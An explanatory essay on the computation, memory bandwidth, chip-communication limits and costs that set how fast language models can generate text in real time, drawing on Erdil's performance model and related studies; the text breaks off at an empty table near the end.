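# Inference Speed and Hardware Requirements for Running Advanced AI in Real Time

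## How a task's cost and its deadline set a minimum speed

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer to a question, a steering command, or the next line of a program. Training, the long and expensive process that gives a model its abilities, comes first and can take months, but during inference someone or something is usually waiting for the output. A driverless car has to brake before it reaches a pedestrian, and a voice assistant that pauses for four seconds before each reply is hard to talk to. Engineers call a system real-time when it is fast enough to meet deadlines like these.

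A model's speed depends on its hardware, which costs money and uses electricity. Inference speed therefore matters to anyone who sells AI, and it would also affect what happens if AI reached human-level ability across the board. If such a system needed a warehouse of chips to keep pace with one person, few organisations could run one. If a gaming computer were enough, nearly anyone could, and a large data centre could run a great many copies, or fewer copies at many times human speed. Both high and low estimates of the hardware required start by dividing the amount of computation a task needs by the time allowed for it.

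### Operations, bytes and steps in a row

If a task takes W arithmetic operations and the result is due in T seconds, the hardware must perform at least W/T operations per second. AI work is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A task of 10^15 FLOP due in one second needs 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the standard data-centre AI chip of 2023 and 2024. If the same task is due in an hour, it needs only 2.8 × 10^11 FLOP/s, which a laptop can reach.

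No chip keeps all its arithmetic units busy all the time, so *MLSYS·IM* (Janapa Reddi, 2026), a software framework for estimating the performance of AI systems from a few equations, multiplies peak speed by an efficiency factor. At 40% efficiency, a chip needs a peak speed of 2.5 times W/T. A machine slower than W/T will certainly miss the deadline, but even with the efficiency correction, exceeding W/T doesn't guarantee meeting it.

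Memory is a common reason for such a miss. A model's learned numbers, called parameters or weights, are normally stored in memory beside the processor and must reach it before it can multiply them. If the task involves moving B bytes within T seconds, the memory bandwidth (bytes per second from memory to the arithmetic units) must be at least B/T. Janapa Reddi uses this bound to calculate the minimum bandwidth a service must buy to meet the response time it has promised its customers.

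Order matters too. Some steps need the result of the step before, and extra processors cannot shorten a chain of such steps. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967, and engineers now call it Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel, then N processors speed up the whole job by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If a job takes 10 seconds on one processor and 95% of the work can run in parallel, 64 processors can finish it in 0.65 seconds, which is 15.4 times faster. A thousand processors can finish it in 0.51 seconds. Adding more can't reduce the time below 0.5 seconds, because the other 5% of the work must run serially. Meeting a 0.4-second deadline would require a processor that does each step faster or an algorithm with fewer sequential steps.

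The same formula applies to AI agents, systems that carry out a job by operating other software. If an agent spends 40% of its time waiting for web pages to load and programs to compile, even an infinitely fast model would speed up the job by only a factor of 2.5.

### How a language model writes text

Large language models process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by its parameters and adds up the products. This takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the rule of thumb is that a model performs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. The rule leaves out the work of relating a token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network,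 so the rule counts only their active parameters, though the inactive ones still take up memory.

Inference has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, since they are all available at the start. During decode, the model generates its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to read the model's weights again, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens.

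For example, a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits (2 bytes) each has 140 GB of weights. To write one token for one user, the hardware must read all 140 GB and perform about 140 billion FLOP. If a token is due every 50 milliseconds, or 20 times a second, the hardware needs at least 2.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth (140 GB / 0.05 s) and 2.8 trillion FLOP/s of arithmetic throughput.

An H100 has a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s and a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, according to the figures Janapa Reddi uses. Its peak arithmetic rate would let it write at 350 times the required speed, but its bandwidth would allow only about 1.2 times. The chip also has only 80 GB of memory, so the model does not fit on it. Two H100s can hold the model, and with their joint bandwidth of 6.7 TB/s each token takes at least 21 milliseconds, before adding the KV cache and the time the chips spend combining their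 partial results. Storing each parameter in 8 bits would halve the bandwidth needed but might reduce the quality of the output.

During prefill, arithmetic requires more hardware than memory bandwidth does. In Janapa Reddi's example, a 70-billion-parameter model has 50 milliseconds to produce the *first* token of its reply, and it must process the whole prompt first. A 1,000-token prompt requires 2 × 70 billion × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP within those 50 milliseconds, or 2,800 trillion FLOP/s. The weights need to cross from memory only once for all 1,000 tokens, so the bandwidth demand is the same 2.8 TB/s as before, but the arithmetic requires about three H100s at their theoretical peak, or six at half of it.

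Even with faster memory, decode speed would still be limited because a model's layers must run in order. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a large model performs about 200 successive matrix multiplications per token, which take about 20 milliseconds in total, giving a speed of 50 tokens a second. Deployed systems have since exceeded that rate. Each multiplication could be made faster, but the multiplications still have to happen in order.

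### Latency, throughput and two kinds of deadline

Latency is the time from a request, or from one output step, to the next result. Throughput is the total output per second over all users. Throughput can rise while latency stays the same because one pass through the weights can serve many people at once. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model handles a batch of 32 requests and still completes a step every 50 milliseconds. Throughput rises from 20 tokens a second to 640, but each user still gets 20. The arithmetic needed rises to 90 trillion FLOP/s, which is under a tenth of one H100's peak. Companies like large batches because extra users add almost nothing to the cost of serving the model until the arithmetic units or the memory fill up.

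None of this helps a person or agent who wants a single answer sooner. A data centre's total tokens per day is therefore a poor guide to whether any one stream is fast enough for a given purpose. That depends on single-stream speed, the tokens per second for one user or agent.

High throughput can even increase latency, because jobs have to wait in a queue. Janapa Reddi includes a textbook formula for the average wait when jobs arrive at random at a shared machine: ρ / (2μ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the fraction of time the machine is busy and 1/μ is the time one job takes. The average wait is half a job's length at 50% load and nine and a half times a job's length at 95% load. An operator who wants quick responses therefore has to leave expensive hardware idle for part of the day.

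How much idle hardware is worth paying for depends on what happens when a result comes late. With a soft deadline, a late result loses only some of its value. A chatbot that takes a second longer than usual is annoying but still useful. Service contracts for such systems typically promise a percentile, for instance that 95% of first tokens will arrive within 50 milliseconds, which allows one in twenty to be late. With a hard deadline, a late result counts as a failure. For example, a command to close a robot's hand is useless once the ball it was meant to catch has gone past. Such a system has to meet its deadline even in the worst case it will encounter, so checking its average or percentile speed is not enough.

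### Could a 286 do it?

The calculations so far assumed that W is known. Nobody knows W for general intelligence, and this uncertainty is behind a dispute about a chip from 1982.

In a written conversation (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked how much better algorithms alone could improve what existing hardware can do. He pointed to an OpenAI analysis that had found a 44-fold gain over seven years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, thought the room for improvement was far larger. He said a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent intelligence at human speed on a 286, the Intel processor in many late-1980s office computers, though it might have less fine motor control, "or maybe not, I don't know." He was more cautious about human programmers, saying it would not surprise him if, after a century or a millennium of trying,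 they got artificial general intelligence (AGI) to run on a home computer from 1995.

A commenter on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post about Yudkowsky's forecasting record, treated the 286 claim as a problem in W and T. The task is to catch a ball thrown from 10 to 15 feet away, which sets a hard deadline of well under a second. The chip is the fastest 286 on Intel's datasheet, running at 12.5 million clock cycles a second. It receives three greyscale images of 320 by 240 pixels and finds the ball by applying a small filter that takes 9 multiplications and 9 additions per pixel. At 13 cycles per multiplication and 7 per addition, each pixel takes 180 cycles, or 14.4 microseconds, and each image takes 1.1 seconds. Processing all three images takes 3.3 seconds, which misses the deadline.

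The mismatch is larger with ordinary video. A feed of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second delivers 9.2 million pixels every second, which leaves the chip 1.36 clock cycles for each. One addition per pixel would need five times the available speed, one multiplication and one addition would need 15 times, and the commenter's filter would need 133 times. The video would also exceed the chip's bandwidth, which the commenter puts at two bytes every four cycles, or 6.25 MB/s. At one byte per pixel, the video comes in at 9.2 MB/s. A bus twice as fast as the chip's would spend about three quarters of its time loading the video.

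The chip may not need to process every pixel. Another commenter, an engineer who had worked on computer vision before neural networks took over, objected that nobody wrote such programs that way on slow machines. Programmers would check one pixel in sixteen, find the interesting region, and then follow only that region from frame to frame. The engineer had once used this kind of cropping to take a program from 8 frames a second at full processor load to 30 frames a second at 5% load. A modern image sensor can also shrink the image before sending it to the processor. Human vision is similarly selective, with sharp detail in only about one degree of the visual field.

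Sampling one pixel in sixteen from the 640 by 480 feed leaves 576,000 pixels a second and about 22 cycles for each, enough for one multiplication and one addition, with almost no cycles left for thinking. Tracking only a small window of the image would free up more. The per-pixel reply therefore works only if the chip must process whole frames, at roughly that resolution and frame rate, with no help from the camera, and only if the job includes live vision. Blind people have general intelligence, and a text-only system would have no pixels to process. Yudkowsky did say "human-equivalent", so it is fair to ask about catching balls, but he had also hedged on motor control.

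An objection based on memory is stronger than the pixel argument because it does not depend on eyesight. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, finds the pixel argument plausible but adds that a 286 can address at most 16 MB of memory, whatever algorithm it runs. Byrnes suspects that human-equivalent behaviour requires more stored knowledge than that, and that the chip is too slow to work out the missing knowledge each time it is needed. This is a hunch, but the burden of proof is on those who claim a 286 is enough, and Byrnes knew of no written justification for that claim. There is also no agreed answer to the first commenter's closing question about how the number of operations in general intelligence grows with the size of the problem. Without one, W/T can rule out particular methods on a 286, such as filtering full frames of video, but cannot rule out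 general intelligence on a 286 altogether.

### What counts as human speed

T is also a problem. Judging whether an AI runs at human speed requires a figure for how fast people think, and writers on AI have mostly used words per unit of time.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts human thought at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. It compares that total with the output of OpenAI's GPT-5 to estimate how many "digital workers" the company could run. AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, uses a higher figure. Its hardware supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words per second, which implies a human speed of 600 words a minute. Neither source derives its figure. Both figures look like round assumptions about silent speech, and they differ by a factor of 1.6.

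Measured rates of inner speech are lower. *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?*, a personal web page that tries to add up a lifetime's words, converts an experiment on syllable rates into about 260 words a minute during inner speech. But in studies where a beeper sounds at random and people note what was in their mind just before, they report inner speech in only 20 to 23% of moments. Averaged over the waking day, that makes about 60 words a minute. *The Quiet Mind*, a blog essay on the same research, describes the rest as images, sensations and what the psychologist Russell Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, a definite thought with no words or pictures attached.

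Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister at the California Institute of Technology measured human output in bits, the information in the choices a person makes. From typing, Rubik's cube contests and memory competitions, they estimated about 10 bits a second, compared with roughly a billion bits a second coming in through the senses, as BrainFacts (2025) reports. Smithsonian Magazine gives the example of an expert typist, whose 120 words a minute amount to 10 bits a second, or 5 bits a word. At 5 bits a word, the 10 words a second in AI 2027 would carry 50 bits a second, five times what Zheng and Meister think anyone manages. But their figure describes the brain's output and doesn't limit how much computation went into choosing each bit, so it cannot be used as W.

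The deeper problem with counting words is that a word of human thought and a model's token may not represent the same amount of work. Epoch AI tried a second method that shows this. On software tasks collected by METR, a group that tests AI systems, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would get through only about 30,000 tokens in that hour. To finish in the same time, the model would have to produce between 28 and 280 tokens per second.

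| Measure of human speed | Words per minute | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Inner speech, averaged over the waking day | 60 | 1.3 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 2.7 |
| Inner speech while it is going on | 260 | 5.8 |
| Thought, according to Epoch AI | 380 | 8.4 |
| Thought, implied by Dean | 600 | 13 |
| Finishing METR's software tasks as fast as a person, for GPT-5 | – | 28 to 280 |

The lowest and highest entries differ by a factor of about 200, so a system could run at "20 times human speed" by one row's measure and slower than people by another's. The task-based row is limited because it covers only one model and one kind of work. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest.

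Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT found that the kinds of problem that take people longest also take the most tokens for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Token counts are therefore evidence of which problems are harder, but they don't establish how many tokens equal a minute of human thought, and a more efficient model could halve its tokens per task without generating them any faster. A claim about human speed is more reliable if it compares how long a person and a model take to finish the same task to the same standard.

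## Performance models: what limits one stream of tokens

Two H100s take at least 21 milliseconds per token to read the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, and four take about half as long. A large data centre has tens of thousands of chips, but there is a limit to how much an operator can speed up a single stream by adding more. *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (Steinhardt, 2022) estimated that a big enough cluster of A100s, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, could run the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla at about 0.7 milliseconds per token, or 1,400 tokens a second. Two years later, the fastest commercial service running a model of that size on Nvidia chips reached about 150 tokens a second.

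In *Inference Economics of Language Models* (2025), Ege Erdil of Epoch AI tried to explain why services were so much slower than this. The paper's performance model is a set of equations that calculate the time per token from a language model's dimensions and a chip's specifications. The equations imply a top speed that no number of chips can exceed, because chips that share a model spend part of every step waiting for one another.

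### One chip and the critical batch size

Erdil starts with a single chip and short prompts. The chip can read the weights and do the arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long a step takes:

time per token = max( pP/B , 2Pb/C )

Here P is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, b the batch size and C the chip's arithmetic speed in FLOP/s. The reading time, pP/B, is the same for any batch. The arithmetic time grows in proportion to the batch. They are equal at the critical batch size:

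b* = pC / 2B

P cancels out, so the critical batch does not depend on model size. For an H100 with 16-bit parameters it is 2 × 989 / (2 × 3.35), or about 295 requests. Storing parameters in 8 bits halves p, but the chip also does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, so b* stays the same.

Below 295 simultaneous requests, adding a user does not slow the others. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters that take up 16 GB. One H100 reads them in 4.8 milliseconds, so it can generate 209 tokens a second for one user or for each of 295. At a rent of $2 an hour, the chip costs $2.65 per million tokens with one user and about one cent with 295. Beyond 295, more requests slow everyone down without lowering the cost per token, so the operator does better to start another copy of the model on another chip.

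Real systems slow down earlier than this. *SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena et al., 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on eight H200s, a version of the H100 with faster memory, and found that the time per token rose more than 3.5-fold as the batch size grew from 1 to 256. The formula predicts a rise of about a quarter. It leaves out the KV cache, which grows with each additional request.

### Adding chips adds waiting

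To get below 4.8 milliseconds, or to run a model too big for one chip, the operator gives each chip a slice of every weight matrix. Each chip then reads only its slice, but it also computes only part of each result. The chips have to add their parts and share the sum, in an exchange called an all-reduce, before any of them can begin the next multiplication.

Erdil counts four all-reduces per layer, one for each multiplication that depends on the result of the previous one. Two are in attention, the part of a layer that relates a token to earlier ones, and two are in the feedforward block that follows. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so it needs 320 sequential all-reduces for each token.

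The time each all-reduce takes depends on how many chips are involved. Erdil models the chips as a ring in which each passes partial sums to its neighbour. In a ring of r chips, the data makes 2(r − 1) hops, half to add up the partial sums and half to distribute the total. Erdil allows 1 microsecond per hop, based on figures Nvidia published in 2019. With many chips, it is best to cut each matrix both lengthwise and crosswise, so that each sum involves only about √N of the N chips. With 25 chips in a five-by-five grid, an all-reduce involves five chips and takes eight hops.

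Let R be the time one chip would need to read all the weights, and let h be the number of layers times the number of all-reduces per layer times the time for one hop. If the batch is no larger than b*, then

time per token = 2h(√N − 1) + R/N

More chips reduce the reading time R/N but increase the waiting time 2h(√N − 1). The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when h/√N = R/N². Solving for N gives the best number of chips, and putting that back into the formula gives the shortest possible time:

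N* = (R/h)^(2/3)

minimum time per token = 3 h^(2/3) R^(1/3) − 2h

If R is smaller than h, a single chip is fastest.

For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, R is 140 GB divided by 3.3 TB/s, or 42 milliseconds, and h is 320 × 1 microsecond, or 0.32 milliseconds. The ratio is about 133, and 133^(2/3) is 26 chips. The minimum time is about 4.3 milliseconds, which Erdil's table lists as 234 tokens a second. Other chip counts in the same formula give these results:

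| H100s | Reading (ms) | Waiting (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 89 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 155 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 219 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 194 |
| 256 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 102 |

The last ten chips before the optimum add only 7% to the speed. Beyond the optimum, each new chip adds more waiting time than it saves in reading time, and 256 chips are slower than eight.

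Steinhardt's much higher figure includes a fixed delay of about 1.5 microseconds for each of 160 multiplications. Erdil's formula has 320 delays, and each gets longer as more chips are used. On 512 chips, the low end of what Steinhardt's layout needs for a large model, these delays alone would add up to about 14 milliseconds per token.

Steinhardt also gave a rule for increasing speed further. The layout divides each matrix into square blocks, one per chip. Shrinking both the side of the block and the batch by a factor of k leaves each chip with k³ times less arithmetic, which it does k times less efficiently, so it finishes k² times faster. Erdil restates this as a tradeoff that could be repeated indefinitely, with eight times the chips giving four times the speed at twice the cost per token. Steinhardt knew that delays of a few microseconds per layer would eventually end these gains, but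 left them out of the rule.

Google's engineers had also expected more chips to keep helping. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas et al., 2022) derived a communication time that falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of chips, when a matrix is split along both dimensions. The formula divides the bytes each chip must send by the speed of its links, and adding chips reduces those bytes. This reduction matters for big batches, but a single user's messages are so small that nearly all the communication time is the delay at each hop.

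### Square-root scaling

When the best number of chips is large, the −2h in the formula matters little, and the minimum time is roughly 3 h^(2/3) R^(1/3). R is inversely proportional to memory bandwidth, so speed grows only with the cube root of bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth shortens the time per token by about 20%, while halving the hop time shortens it by 37%. For a single stream on many chips, a faster all-reduce therefore helps more than faster memory. The opposite is true for a model running on one chip at home, where all the time is spent reading from memory.

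For a similar reason, adding layers slows generation more than widening them does, because extra layers increase both h and R while extra width increases only R. Some models, including Google's PaLM, run the attention and feedforward parts of each layer in parallel, which can cut the all-reduces from four per layer to two. By Erdil's formula, a 70-billion-parameter model built that way could reach about 360 tokens a second on 41 H100s.

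Designers of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, have tended to increase the number of layers with roughly the fourth root of the parameter count. In that case h^(2/3) grows as P^(1/6) and R^(1/3) as P^(1/3), and their product grows as P^(1/2). A model with four times the parameters therefore takes about twice as long per token, even when each model has its ideal number of chips. Erdil's maxima for H100s follow this pattern:

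| Model | Best number of H100s | Shortest time per token (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 1.0 | 966 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 4.3 | 234 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 6.8 | 148 |
| PaLM 540B | 79 | 11.6 | 86 |
| GPT-4 (from an unofficial description) | 173 | 17.9 | 56 |

Erdil checked the rule against measurements that are now several years old. From a chart by Pope and colleagues, Erdil read best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, running on Google's TPU v4 chips. Scaling up from the smallest model's 4 milliseconds, a square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two. Pope and colleagues had already described the relationship as approximately a square root. In the text, they report 28.5 milliseconds for the largest model with 8-bit weights and 36.9 with 16-bit weights, and Erdil's reading of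 32 falls between these two measurements.

The commercial data came from Artificial Analysis, a firm that measures AI services, in 2024. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens a second. From that speed, the square-root rule predicts 135 tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for one with 405 billion, and Erdil found both consistent with what leading providers offered. The cube-root rule fit the data about as well. Groq's chips keep the weights in SRAM, very fast on-chip memory, with a bandwidth of up to 80 TB/s per chip, 24 times that of an H100. The rule predicts a speedup of 2.9, the cube root of 24, and Groq's service was two to three times as fast as the best one on Nvidia hardware.

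These checks support the exponents better than they support the maxima. The 400 tokens a second for Llama 3 8B is about 41% of the 966 in the table. Erdil had warned that the short formula would overestimate the speed of small models, because it leaves out the fixed time needed to start each all-reduce.

In a fuller version of the model, that delay is 6.8 microseconds, and launching each multiplication takes another 4 microseconds. For Llama 3 70B, these two delays alone add up to 3.5 milliseconds per token. With them included, ordinary decoding could not have matched the best commercial offer for that model, even with 8-bit weights. Erdil concluded that the provider was probably using speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, or had better communication software than the model assumed. The short formula therefore came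 close to commercial speeds partly because it left out both these delays and a speedup that offset them.

Erdil also used the fuller model to compare three generations of Nvidia chips running Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights. The maximum speed rose from 105 tokens a second on the V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. The number of chips needed changed much more, falling from 102 to 32 to 24.

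### What speed costs

Under the short formula, the fastest setup can still run a full critical batch, and Erdil shows that its cost per token is only about three times the cost of the arithmetic alone. Erdil calls this unrealistic because the formula assumes unlimited bandwidth between chips. In practice, every request in the batch adds bytes to every all-reduce. With 100 requests and a model 10,000 numbers wide, this adds about 16 microseconds per all-reduce, or 5 milliseconds over 320 all-reduces, which is longer than the whole 4.3-millisecond step. A fast service therefore has to run small batches, so fewer users share the cost of reading the weights.

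The fuller model takes this into account. For each language model, it searches over chip counts and batch sizes to find the frontier of setups that no other setup beats on both speed and cost. The table below shows, for each of five language models, the fastest setup and the one Erdil expects providers to choose. All the setups use speculative decoding and H100s priced at $2 an hour.

| Model | Fastest: tokens per second | Chips | Expected: tokens per second | Chips | Batch | Cost per million tokens |
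|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (8-bit) | 189 | 24 | 107 | 7 | 136 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (8-bit) | 122 | 48 | 61 | 8 | 58 | $1.31 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 199 | 125 | 128 | 23 | 197 | $0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (8-bit) | 215 | 14 | 116 | 54 | 247 | $1.10 |
| GPT-4 | 106 | 460 | 61 | 100 | 213 | $4.53 |

The fastest setups serve one request at a time. For Llama 3 70B, that means renting 24 chips for $48 an hour to produce 189 tokens a second, or about $70 per million tokens. The customer would pay about 260 times as much per token as in the expected setup for less than twice the speed.

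Few buyers need to go to that extreme, because the first few dozen requests in a batch barely slow one another down. Pope and colleagues raised the decode batch for PaLM 540B to 64 with negligible effect on latency. On 64 chips, their fast setup took 28 milliseconds per token with 64 requests, and another setup took 94 milliseconds with 512. By their figures, the fast setup was 3.3 times as fast but used about 2.4 times as much chip time per token, although its 8-bit weights account for part of the speed gain.

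To predict which point on the frontier providers choose, Erdil assumes that a token's value to a customer is proportional to speed raised to some power α, and that providers offer the point with the most value per dollar. At α = 3, a token that arrives twice as fast is worth eight times as much. Erdil picked a value of about 3 because it reproduced the speeds on the market in 2024, though the caption of the table of expected setups says 4. The frontier comes from hardware specifications, but Erdil fitted α to choices providers had already made, so the model can't independently explain those choices.

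More recent prices give another estimate of α. In *Reiner Pope*, a Dwarkesh Podcast blackboard lecture from April 2026, the interviewer notes that several coding assistants sell a "fast mode" with 2.5 times the speed for six times the price. A customer who is indifferent between fast and normal mode at these prices has an α of about 2. Pope, who led the Google study and now runs the chip company MatX, attributes the premium mainly to smaller batches.

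He also explains why a "slow mode" would save little money. Once the batch is large, each user's share of the cost of reading the weights is already close to zero. The costs of the arithmetic and the KV cache remain, and users can't share those however long they wait. There is also no gain from making a step longer than the time a chip takes to read its entire memory, because the chip would only have time to read some of it twice. That time is 24 milliseconds for an H100 and about 15 for Nvidia's newer Rubin generation. Pope gives 20 milliseconds as a common interval between steps, or 50 tokens a second for each user.

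### Mixture-of-experts models

The parts of a mixture-of-experts model that only some tokens use are small networks in the feedforward blocks, called experts. For one user they are a large advantage, since the chips read only the experts that the token needs. The advantage shrinks as the batch grows, because different tokens need different experts. If one expert in s is active for each token, and tokens choose at random, Erdil's formula for the share of experts that a batch of b requests needs is

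1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

If one expert in 32 is active for each token, a single request needs 3% of the experts, ten requests need 27%, and a hundred need 96%. At commercial batch sizes, nearly all the weights must therefore be read from memory at every step, even though each token uses only a small part of them. Erdil's figures for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with about 700 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, reflect this. Its fastest setup, which serves one request, needs 14 chips, while the setup Erdil expects providers to use needs 54.

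The critical batch grows too, because the chip reads all the parameters but does arithmetic with only the active ones. In the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, Pope multiplies the usual 300 by the ratio of all experts to active ones, which he takes as 8 for DeepSeek, to get 2,400 requests. The parameter counts he quotes have a ratio of about 19, which would give nearly 5,700. Even with the lower number, a service that produces a token for each of some 2,000 users about 64 times a second has to sell 128,000 tokens a second to reach its lowest cost per token.

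Operators usually place different experts on different chips. Erdil finds that this takes far less communication than slicing every matrix across all the chips. But any chip may have to send data to any other, so placing experts on separate chips works best inside one rack. Fast links join the 72 chips in an Nvidia Blackwell rack, while links between racks are about eight times slower. For the lowest latency, Taneja and colleagues prefer to slice the matrices, because separating the experts loads the chips unevenly. With a single token, only a few chips would read from memory, and most of the memory bandwidth would go unused.

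### Long contexts

So far the KV cache has been small enough to ignore, but it becomes large when a user supplies a long document or an agent has been working for hours. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 KB of cache for each earlier token. At 100,000 tokens, that is 36 GB for one request, compared with 244 GB for the weights.

If the chips share the cache evenly, a lone user's stream slows by only about 5%, because the chips read 15% more bytes and the minimum time grows with the cube root of the bytes read. The operator is affected much more, because every request has its own cache. A bigger batch therefore doesn't reduce the cache reading per request, and with more than seven such requests the caches take longer to read than the weights. Erdil calculates that cache reading alone costs at least $6.06 per million output tokens on H100s at $2 an hour.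 A provider can't lower this cost by slowing the service down, so memory bandwidth matters more for long contexts than for short ones.

Model designers can shrink the cache. In the original transformer, each of the parallel attention units, called heads, keeps its own stored values, and Erdil estimates that a chip reading such a cache would use less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity. In most newer models, several heads share stored values. DeepSeek-V3 compresses them to about 60 KB per token, a sixth of Mistral's figure, but this requires four times as much attention arithmetic. Arithmetic rather than bandwidth can limit its speed at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

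A long prompt also delays the *first* token, because with standard attention the work of prefill grows with the square of the prompt's length. Epoch AI measured this delay on commercial services in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol took 1.3 seconds to begin answering a prompt of 50,000 tokens and 17.4 seconds for one of 850,000. With the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt increased the delay by 0.14 seconds when the prompt was 100,000 tokens long and by 0.32 seconds when it was a million. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the increase was 0.13 seconds at both lengths. Epoch AI infers that the Claude models rely much less on standard attention. Anthropic hasn't published their design, but several open models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, use standard attention in only one of every four layers.

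### How quickly the maxima go out of date

The time for an all-reduce, the most important number in these formulas, depends on software as well as on the chip. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's paper, gives 30 microseconds for one common Nvidia method on eight H100s, even if the message is a single byte. Erdil's fuller model assumes a faster method with a startup time of 6.8 microseconds. *flash-comm* (Wang, Li and Zhao, November 2026) reported 2.54 microseconds for a complete all-reduce of 1 KB on H100s. At 320 all-reduces per token, these times add up to 9.6, 2.2 and 0.8 milliseconds per token on the same model of chip.

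Newer software also changes how communication time depends on the number of chips. In the ring that Erdil describes, every extra chip adds hops. *Every μs Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026) tested a "one-shot" method in which every chip writes its part directly into the memory of all the others at once. On four of Nvidia's GB200 chips, this cut the time for a small all-reduce from 11.0 to 2.37 microseconds. The minimum time the hardware allows is 1.4 microseconds for any number of chips, made up of two trips to a chip's own cache and one write to another chip. With 64 chips and very small messages, the best versions took at most 2.4 microseconds, about 70% more than the minimum.

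The count of four all-reduces per layer may also need revising. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a simulator of language-model inference, uses two, with a startup delay that grows only slowly with the number of chips. Two per layer at 2.4 microseconds each would delay each Llama 3 70B token by 0.4 milliseconds on 64 chips, compared with 4.5 milliseconds in Erdil's short formula. Within a single rack, it may therefore be worthwhile to use well over 26 chips.

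Complete systems have gained much less than that comparison suggests. With the new software, Shen and colleagues shortened the time per token by 7 to 13% on four chips and by 9 to 11% on eight. Wang and colleagues profiled a workload in which all-reduces took only 11.4% of the decoding time to begin with.

An experiment by Taneja and colleagues indicates where the rest goes. Llama 3.1 8B took 2.73 milliseconds per token on one H200 and 1.43 on eight, so eight times the hardware less than doubled the speed. Starting from the same 2.73 milliseconds, Erdil's short formula predicts 0.81 on eight chips, of which 0.47 is waiting. The measured all-reduce time was close to the predicted wait, at 0.43 milliseconds, or 30% of the total. The other 1.0 millisecond would have been about 0.34 if reading the weights had sped up eightfold. Taneja and colleagues list delays inside each chip and poor use of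 its memory bandwidth among the obstacles to ideal scaling, and the short formula includes neither.

Erdil's equations are useful for identifying which resource limits a stream and roughly how much adding more of it would help. They can't establish a permanent speed limit for a 70-billion-parameter model, because the maximum of 234 tokens a second applies only to H100s with one-microsecond hops around a ring. Calculating the maximum for a newer chip requires first measuring how long its all-reduces take.

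## Limit studies of coming hardware

A limit study calculates the highest speed that future hardware could reach. It assumes values, usually favourable ones, for quantities that cannot be measured yet, such as the time an all-reduce takes. In 2025 researchers at Nvidia built LIMINAL, a model for such studies, and they have revised it since. It covers systems of up to 128 chips and five ways of storing an AI model's weights. HBM3 (high-bandwidth memory), which the H100 uses, consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor, and HBM4 is its 2026 successor. 3D-stacked DRAM puts the same dense kind of memory directly above or below the processor. The other two designs keep everything in SRAM, either on separate chips or on one processor the size of a silicon wafer.

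### The equation and its results

LIMINAL calculates the time for one decoding step as

time per step = max( compute time , memory time ) + exposed time

The first part matches Erdil's formula for a single chip. Exposed time is waiting that can't overlap with other work. When chips share every layer, it equals the time per synchronization multiplied by the number of synchronizations per layer and the number of layers. If different groups of chips hold different layers, each handoff between groups adds a little more. With one user, the chips use 1% or less of their arithmetic capacity, so the step takes the memory time plus the exposed time.

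In Erdil's formula, each synchronization takes longer as the number of chips grows, whereas LIMINAL takes the synchronization time as an input, ranging from 0.2 to 10 microseconds. Adding chips in LIMINAL therefore keeps helping as long as the network can synchronize them in the assumed time.

Sankaralingam, in *Serving Intelligence*, a talk by one of LIMINAL's developers, gives these speeds for one user on HBM3-class chips:

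| Model | Tokens per second, 8 chips | Tokens per second, 128 chips |
|---|---|---|
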